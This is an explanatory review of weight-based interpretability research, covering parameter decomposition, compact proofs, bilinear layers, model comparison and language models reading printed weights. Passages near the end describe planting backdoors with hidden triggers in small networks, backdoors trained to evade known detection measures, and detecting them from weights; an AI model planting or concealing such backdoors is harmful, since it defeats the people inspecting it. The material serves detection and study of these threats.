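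### What it found in a language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding table. The decomposition left that table whole and split the model's 24 other matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 pieces were important at each position in the text, or about 2% of those in use.

The pieces reproduce the model well when they are all present. The original has a loss of 2.71, and the sum of the pieces without $\Delta$ has 2.72. The loss rises to 2.84 with random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces left in, depending on the cut-off. In that last case, perplexity rises from the original's 15 or so to between 19 and 20.5. At a loss of 3.02, the reduced model predicts no better than the original did after 8% of its training. So 205 pieces per position capture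 a lot of what this model does, but they miss much of what it learned later in training.

The results against an adversary are weaker. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the search for bad masks ran for 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions had nothing to do with the original ones. Some combinations of pieces classed as unimportant therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be much more robust.

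They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, however the researchers counted the parts. But VPD had an advantage on this measure because it was trained on the model's final predictions, whereas the transcoders were trained to copy each layer's output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every case, although it handled differences between the training and test objectives better than the transcoders did. In a test where a language model had to pick the odd one out from a set of texts, VPD's parts were about as coherent as features from ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

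VPD's advantage over transcoders was clearer when the number of available parts changed. Larger transcoders tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so the parts found depend on the transcoder's size. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of parts, and the number in use stayed about the same.

#### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but several heads can share a job. VPD decomposes the query matrices of all the heads in a layer together, and does the same with the key matrices, so a single piece can span several heads. For each head, the query-key product then becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

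$$W_Q^T W_K = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\left(u_{Q,c} \cdot u_{K,c'}\right) v_{K,c'}^T$$

Each term measures how strongly something at the current position draws attention to something at an earlier position. The number in brackets stays the same when a matrix $A$ changes a head's query and key weights without changing its behaviour, so these pairs are safer to interpret than the individual entries of the query or key matrix.

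In the second attention layer, one query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. Together, they make several heads attend to the last few tokens. Of the query pieces the researchers removed, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent positions. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head that had much of it. This is strong evidence that the heads share a single job, which someone reading them one at a time would have described several times.

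Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there". It interacts with two key pieces that respond to those words, mostly in one head. These interactions sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Looking only at what activates the query piece would suggest that it detects linking verbs, but wouldn't show that its importance usually depends on an earlier word.

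#### Six pieces or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces that produce this prediction, both with and without an adversary.

| | Found without an adversary | Found with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with the other pieces removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her" with the worst masks for the other pieces | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

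Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely after it. Removing one of the four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so this interpretation is at least partly right. But the six pieces alone give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out everything that favours other words. Drori's circuits in weight-sparse models had the same fault. The researchers suspect that it affects most published methods that find a small circuit by learning which parts to delete.

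They don't claim to understand the full set of 150. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram.

#### Editing emoticons by hand

In the third layer, six pieces of the MLP output matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one piece with a direction that strongly promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, such as ":o".

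The researchers compared the hand edit with training a small add-on to the same matrix. An add-on trained on ten examples did less damage to the surrounding text than the hand edit, but more to text in general. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers also chose the task because the model had pieces devoted to it.

A successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour normally comes from, and here the researchers overwrote whatever the piece originally wrote. The result does support their account of what the piece *reads*, because if that account were wrong, the new letter would have appeared in the wrong places.

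### Cheaper and larger decompositions

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the largest demonstrations of parameter decomposition are at about 100 million parameters and that the method's ability to scale is still being evaluated. Three other papers from the second half of 2026 describe attempts to scale the method further by dropping one or more of the four requirements.

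#### Only the parts for chosen inputs

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) proposes decomposing only what a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. The leftover $\Delta$ holds everything else. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove $\Delta$, so the pieces must be sufficient without it. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ always stays in, and the pieces still count towards the importance loss, which discourages them from interfering with other tasks.

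They applied this to CSS, a language for styling web pages, in the same four-layer model. They found 1,638 pieces with about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made of only those pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but failed on every other language they tried.

Their best experiment used two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", in a 12-layer model. They found pieces specific to each line and swapped the write directions of two pairs, with some rescaling. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training had not rewarded pieces for working when swapped, and the researchers tried no other pairs, so the swap tested a real prediction about the weights. When they left ordinary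 text out of the training, as Christensen and Smith had done, removing pieces badly damaged the model's predictions on other text. They concede that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

#### Few connections per piece

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) approximates each matrix as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit in the middle then takes input from only a few numbers and contributes to only a few. The method uses no importance function, and fitting needs less than 1% of the data that transcoders or VPD need for a comparable loss. The paper applies it to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B). For the same effect on a task, its circuits had fewer connections than those from transcoders or a version of VPD.

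Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. Errors built up from layer to layer, giving a loss of 3.90, so they retrained the nonzero values, which lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. After retraining, however, the units may no longer describe the original GPT-2. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would also change which connections are zero, and so give different units. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

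They fitted the two factors either to the weights alone, without any data, or to the matrix's outputs on real text. At 75% sparsity, fitting to the weights gave a closer match to the original matrix, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415. But the model predicted text better with the factors fitted to outputs, because their few connections captured directions that the model uses.

#### Pieces tied to activations

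Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions and that activations should be used to choose among them. In their method, each piece of a weight matrix turns on and off together with one feature of the model's activations. The pieces that are on must reproduce the output of their own matrix, so training doesn't require backpropagation through the whole model.

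Researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
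| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD did no better than guessing on the two larger models, even with a higher cut-off for importance. When Yan and colleagues applied the original version to one matrix of GPT-2, its loss stayed too high for a fair comparison. Neither group designed VPD, and its designers used it on a whole model rather than a single matrix, but the two failures suggest that it is hard to transfer.

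Cao and colleagues get better scores, but they leave out the losses that make the pieces add up to the original weights and hold up when several are removed together. Those losses had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. The resulting pieces are readable and useful for editing, but the method is now close to a transcoder, and they describe transcoders as a special case of it. Because the pieces need not be part of the original matrix, they are weaker evidence about it.

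### Does the result describe the model or the training?

All these methods learn their pieces by minimising a loss that someone designed, so the pieces could reflect the loss more than the model. In one early toy model, a network with 50 neurons had to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for 100 inputs. The attribution-based method split its output matrix into about 100 pieces, one for each input, while the stochastic method found what was in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, but in their 2025 paper they attributed the first to a badly chosen setting. The stochastic method also drifted towards one piece per input when they set the importance penalty too high. They could detect that error because the importances fell below 1 and the reconstruction got worse, but the signs might not be as clear in a large language model.

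Another check is to decompose the same model twice from different random starts. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that for the full four-layer decomposition, the best-matching read and write directions had average similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. That is far above chance in a space of 768 dimensions, but too low to say that VPD has found the single correct way to divide this model into parts. Some disagreement is harmless. For example, the two pieces of the identity matrix can point in any two directions at right angles. Nobody has shown how much of the disagreement is harmless in this way. The targeted decompositions agreed much better. Of the 77 pieces found for the two Python lines together, 69 closely matched pieces found for the lines separately.

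Redundancy is a harder problem. In the earlier system, part A contributes 5 and part B supplies it only if A is missing. If we mark A as important and B as removable, no permitted removal changes the output. The same is true if we mark B as important and A as removable, but only the first labeling describes what normally happens. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that a decomposition might lose some redundant mechanisms, and say that nobody has yet dealt with this for full decompositions either.

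The objection is therefore serious, but it weakens some results more than others. In the toy models, where the right parts are known, training with these losses can find them. The Python swap and the shared attention pair passed tests that the training had not included. There is much less evidence that the list of nearly 10,000 pieces is an inventory of the model, since another run would produce a noticeably different list.

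### Parts chosen by their effect on the whole

These methods avoid much of Wen and colleagues' criticism of reading one matrix by itself. VPD chooses the pieces of each matrix by how they affect the full model's final predictions, so two models that share a matrix can get different pieces or different importances for it.

For example, we can again split the input matrix shared by the three two-neuron networks into one piece per neuron. The piece for neuron A is never important in the "and" network, whose output is B, but it is important in the "exclusive or" network whenever either input is 1. The importances are the same for "or" and "exclusive or", so they don't show how the pieces work together, and we still have to read the output weights, −1 and −2, to tell those two networks apart.

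The drawback is that the importances depend on data. They describe what each piece contributes on the text used in training, and can't be read from the weights alone. If a model has a mechanism that responds only to a rare phrase, and the phrase never appears in that text, giving the mechanism its own piece doesn't lower any loss. Its weights will still be in the total, spread over other pieces or left in $\Delta$.

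## What can be proved or predicted from weights without running the model?

A proof can cover every input the network could receive, unlike a decomposition that depends on training text. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an interpretation of some small transformers' weights into guarantees about the models' accuracy. Wu and colleagues later used the same approach on networks that compose permutations.

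### From an interpretation to a guarantee

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starts, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer or normalisation. On average, their output is correct for 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs.

The weights show how they do it. The largest SVD component of the head's query-key matrix is about 620 times as large as the next, and it gives larger numbers higher attention scores, whatever the last number in the list is. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 30, 32, 31 and 28, the head puts about 72% of its attention on the 32, 21% on the 31, 6% on the 30 and less than 1% on the 28. The output-value matrix then copies whatever the head attends to. Copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only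 one input in 7,000 consists entirely of those.

To turn this into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues write a calculation $C$ that takes in a network's weights and gives a number. They then prove, for every network with this design, that

$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{accuracy}$$

The guarantee therefore holds even if someone has misread the network, though the guaranteed number will then be low, possibly zero. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to assess explanations found by any other method.

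Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of the calculation. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Take worst cases for separate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
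| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second calculation uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average of what it takes from each position. If filling the spare positions with copies of any one smaller number can't make the network answer wrongly, filling them with a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. So the calculation only has to check lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points.

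The third calculation avoids checking every such combination by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately. This can be too pessimistic. Suppose two parts contribute 10 and 0 when the largest number is odd, and 0 and 10 when it is even. Their total is always 10, but their worst cases add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. In this example, the first part would always be 10 and the second always 0, so the worst cases would add up to the correct total of 10. In the real networks, this raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

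Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose query-key grid was closer to a single SVD piece, so a guarantee's strength also reflects how well the interpretation fits the network.

#### How small errors add up

The query-key grid is the product of four matrices, since the embedding table appears twice. Keeping only the grid's strongest piece causes little error. Keeping only the strongest piece of each of the four matrices would take less computation, because it avoids multiplying out the full grid, but the proof would then have to cover the worst possible combination of the four discarded parts.

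Suppose each of four matrices has a main piece with a strength of 10 and a leftover with a strength of 1. The product of the main pieces can have a strength of 10,000. In the worst case, the leftovers add an error of $11^4 - 10^4 = 4{,}641$. If the leftovers only read from and wrote to directions that the main pieces don't use, the error would be at most 1. In the trained networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless.

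Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice. Multiplying the matrices works for a one-layer model with 64 tokens, but not for a model with dozens of nonlinear layers. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical errors, which would not give a strict guarantee. They also couldn't find a much shorter way to check the copying step, even though the step is easy to describe.

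### Layers that the weights describe exactly

MLP layers are the other obstacle, because of their nonlinear step. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a kind of layer without that step. In gated MLP layers like Llama's, one of the two numbers that each neuron multiplies first passes through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out the function, so a neuron's value is

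$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$$

where $w$ and $v$ are its two lists of weights. Multiplying this out gives only terms in which two inputs are multiplied together. The same is true of any weighted sum of neurons, so we can write each output of the layer as $x^T Q x$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. This is called a quadratic form. If $e_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$, scaled to have length 1, and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues, then

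$$x^T Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern that the layer looks for, and its eigenvalue determines how strongly a match raises or lowers the output.

For example, take one neuron with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, whose value is $x_1 x_2$. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

It has the eigenvector (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −0.5. The formula becomes

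$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel and the output is 0. If both are 1, the second term is 0 and the output is 1. The neuron therefore computes "and" for zeros and ones. The formula also holds for every other input. For example, 3 and −2 give 0.25 − 6.25 = −6. Multiplying $w$ by ten and dividing $v$ by ten leaves $Q$ unchanged, so this kind of rescaling can't mislead a reader.

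#### Digits and hidden rules

Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large. The top two eigenvectors for "5" detect its upper horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely affected accuracy. The top eigenvectors were much the same in separately trained networks, with similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

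They also worked on a puzzle set by other researchers, in which a classifier has to recognise images similar to a secret target or to its negative. Earlier solvers had needed several methods and the original data. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version of the classifier and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computes the similarity to the target. Their method wouldn't have worked on the puzzle's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

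In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues used weights to find a weakness that few normal test images would have exposed. In a digit classifier trained without added noise, some eigenvectors contained odd patterns near the edges of the image, where fewer than 1% of training images have any ink. Without running the network, they used one of these eigenvectors to design a pattern of edge pixels that made the classifier misread other digits as the one they had chosen.

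#### Negation in a language model

Pearce and colleagues studied a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into features. One feature of an MLP layer's output appears after words like "not" and makes words like "good" more likely to come next. The layer produces this feature when its input contains both a negation and a tendency to continue with something bad.

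Two eigenvalues of the feature's matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and the feature works much like the "and" neuron. On its own, a tendency towards negative words activates both eigenvectors equally, so their effects roughly cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. When the feature is active, values computed from only these two eigenvectors have a correlation of 0.76 with its actual activation. The researchers picked this example by hand, but two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most of the features they tested.

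The formula describes the layer exactly, but it doesn't specify what the inputs and outputs mean. In the digit classifiers, the inputs are pixels and the outputs are digits. In the language model, the labels for inputs and outputs come from autoencoders, which learn from activations. The eigenvectors for a given output are at right angles to each other, so they can mix features, just as SVD directions can.

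In Pearce and colleagues' tests, language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard ones for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. The technique can't exactly describe a model that already has a nonlinear step.

### From one layer to a whole network

A stack of bilinear layers still computes sums of products, but each layer doubles the number of inputs that one term can multiply together. After three layers, a term can multiply eight inputs, and there are far too many terms to list. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) instead work out, at each layer, which directions matter to the function the whole network computes.

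They tested this on a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers. It classified 85.4% of them correctly, compared with 87.3% for a similar network with ReLU. At four points in the network, ordinary SVD left the equivalent of 83 to 229 important directions, while their method left only 2 to 13. They could delete about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They also found that the first two layers do little more than add up patterns. Decomposing each layer separately would have missed this.

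In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extended this approach to transformers and used it to compare whole models. They replace softmax in the attention heads with the product of two simpler attention patterns, so the whole model again computes sums of products. For two such models $f$ and $g$, their tensor similarity equals

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x) \cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 \; \mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}}$$

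where the averages are over random inputs from a normal distribution. They can calculate these averages from the weights without generating any inputs. The score is 1 only if the two models compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor, so two models can have very different weights and still score 1.

Researchers tested tensor similarity by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in a one-layer house-number classifier. A small black diamond made the model answer "9" 96% of the time, but its accuracy on normal images did not reveal the backdoor. They then compared versions of the model saved before and after the backdoor was planted, and calculated how much less similar versions from different periods were than versions from the same period. The drop was 0.09 when they compared outputs on normal images, 0.15 when they compared weights one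 by one, and 0.24 with tensor similarity. When they looked only at the output for "9", it was 0.43.

This shows that weights can reveal a change that doesn't appear on normal data. But the method needs an earlier version of the model to compare against, and a change that appears on random inputs may never matter on real ones. The largest model tested was a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of related mathematics, lists interpretability among its least developed uses.

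### Predictions across many networks

For networks that these methods can't handle, researchers have looked for statistical patterns instead. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of trained networks from simple statistics of their weights. According to *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), the predictions accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 \geq 0.98$), but the networks were small and nobody has verified the result for large language models. Martin and Mahoney's WeightWatcher software uses the singular values of weight matrices to predict trends in how well networks generalise.

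Unlike the guarantees of Gross and colleagues, which apply to one particular network, these predictions rely on correlations across the networks that the researchers studied, and they can fail completely for an unusual one. In one experiment in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shuffling the numbers within each array of an image classifier cut its accuracy from 82.4% to 7.8%. The shuffle doesn't change the average or spread of any array, so a predictor that used only those statistics would give both networks the same score. A predictor that used singular values could detect the shuffle, but rotating what one layer writes and leaving the next layer as it was could ruin a network without changing its singular values.

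This matters most when someone has tampered with a network, since a tampered network may not resemble the ones used to find the correlation. Theoretical work also shows that a model's maker can hide some behaviours from any efficient inspection of its weights.

### Models trained to read weights

A network's weights and design fully determine its behaviour, so Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asks why researchers don't simply train one network to interpret another. Much of the earlier work predicted only test performance or the settings used in training. More recent projects aim to give answers in words. For example, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning to train language models to describe how fine-tuning had changed their own weights.

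Kabra and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to read the weights of transformers with only about 2,000. They first trained it to compute a small transformer's output. When it had to compute a whole MLP layer in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which is possible without using the layer's weights. When it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the nonlinear steps, it reached 99.0% on networks outside its training data. This shows that a language model can use another network's weights accurately, but the method is an indirect way of running the network.

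They then trained a reader to answer questions such as whether a network had dead neurons. The training networks had deliberate but harmless faults, and none had backdoors. To test the reader, they turned its answers into a suspicion score for each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. The table shows the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The hand-made measure is based on unusual strength in the value and output matrices of attention.

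| Backdoor | Hand-made measure | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to look normal on known measures | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much fainter | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in the last position, which mostly bypasses attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The trained reader is better at handling attacks that its designers didn't plan for, but it would raise far too many false alarms. In a separate test with only the first kind of backdoor, it caught 94% of backdoored networks at a setting that also flagged 20% of clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, checking 10,000 networks would flag 94 backdoored ones and 1,980 clean ones. Kabra and colleagues say that the reader detects statistical signs of backdoors, not the mechanism itself. Starting from the model that had learned to compute outputs lowered the reader's overall score from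 0.81 to 0.73, so learning to simulate a network did not help it detect most faults.

### General language models and printed weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without special training for the task, could read, repair and write small networks when given their weights as text. Two other papers that month examined the idea with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

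*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* looks only at reading weights. Claude was given the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no code or calculator. It twice correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It also noticed that the output weights divided the classes into vehicles and animals.

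The researcher then rearranged the outputs of one network without changing what it could do. Claude found the two groups in their new places but named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. It evidently took the grouping from the weights and the names from memory. It also identified networks trained on fast-food photographs as CIFAR-10 networks. Given a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy, it described the images as animals and labeled the output for trees "frog".

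Some of Claude's calculations were impressive. For example, it correctly worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. The paper concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with guesses based on famous datasets. Most conditions had only one run. Nobody could trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply, and the results don't show what Claude could do with code.

#### What the replication found

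In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight original experiments with Claude, using fixed grading rules and more attempts. Kundu trained new networks for seven of the experiments, often on different tasks, so the figures below are not a ranking of the two language models.

| Task, from weights alone | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games |
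| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Name the language of a text model | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find the heads that copy text | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Main head found in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Tell which of two models flatters the user | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

In the result most relevant to reading weights, Claude looked for copying heads by multiplying the matrices of different heads together, much as Elhage and colleagues had done by hand. It used code for the arithmetic but did not run the models. It sometimes named extra heads, but every head it named copied more strongly than every head it left out.

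Claude did much worse at identifying the language. Kundu had removed the embedding and unembedding tables, so nothing connected the remaining weights to particular characters. Claude answered "English" all 15 times, even for models trained on Python code and romanised Japanese. It had noticed that the Python model used a much larger set of characters but explained this away.

A network's shape also misled Claude. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to networks that controlled simple simulations, and accidentally gave them the same shape as networks for a lunar-landing task. Claude named the lunar-landing task in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with a different shape, Claude was right in all seven replies that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. But it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't just inventing a task for any set of numbers.

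Claude spotted the flattering model where the original attempt had failed, but Kundu may have made the task easier by supplying the embedding table and vocabulary. These let Claude check which model's heads copied answer labels more strongly. Kundu tested only three pairs of models and didn't remove the heads that Claude named to see whether they caused the behaviour.

The repaired and new networks mostly worked, but they are weak evidence of how well Claude can read weights. Claude edited a network that had never driven a car up a hill, and in all five attempts the edited network succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. But Claude's edits overrode what the network had learned with a textbook rule for the task. The networks Claude wrote from scratch, before it had any feedback, also followed known rules.

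Kundu's last experiment used the same model as the original, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and let Claude test its edits on practice problems. The model usually got stuck repeating itself and ran out of space before answering. Astra had raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by removing one direction from two middle layers. Claude raised it from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing weights near the output to make "Wait" less likely and the end of the reasoning more likely. About a quarter of Claude's gain came from making the model's choice of words more random, which doesn't require changing the weights. As in Wang and Veitch's experiments, edits in different places fixed the same fault. On a small Gemma model that rarely repeats itself, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that helped.
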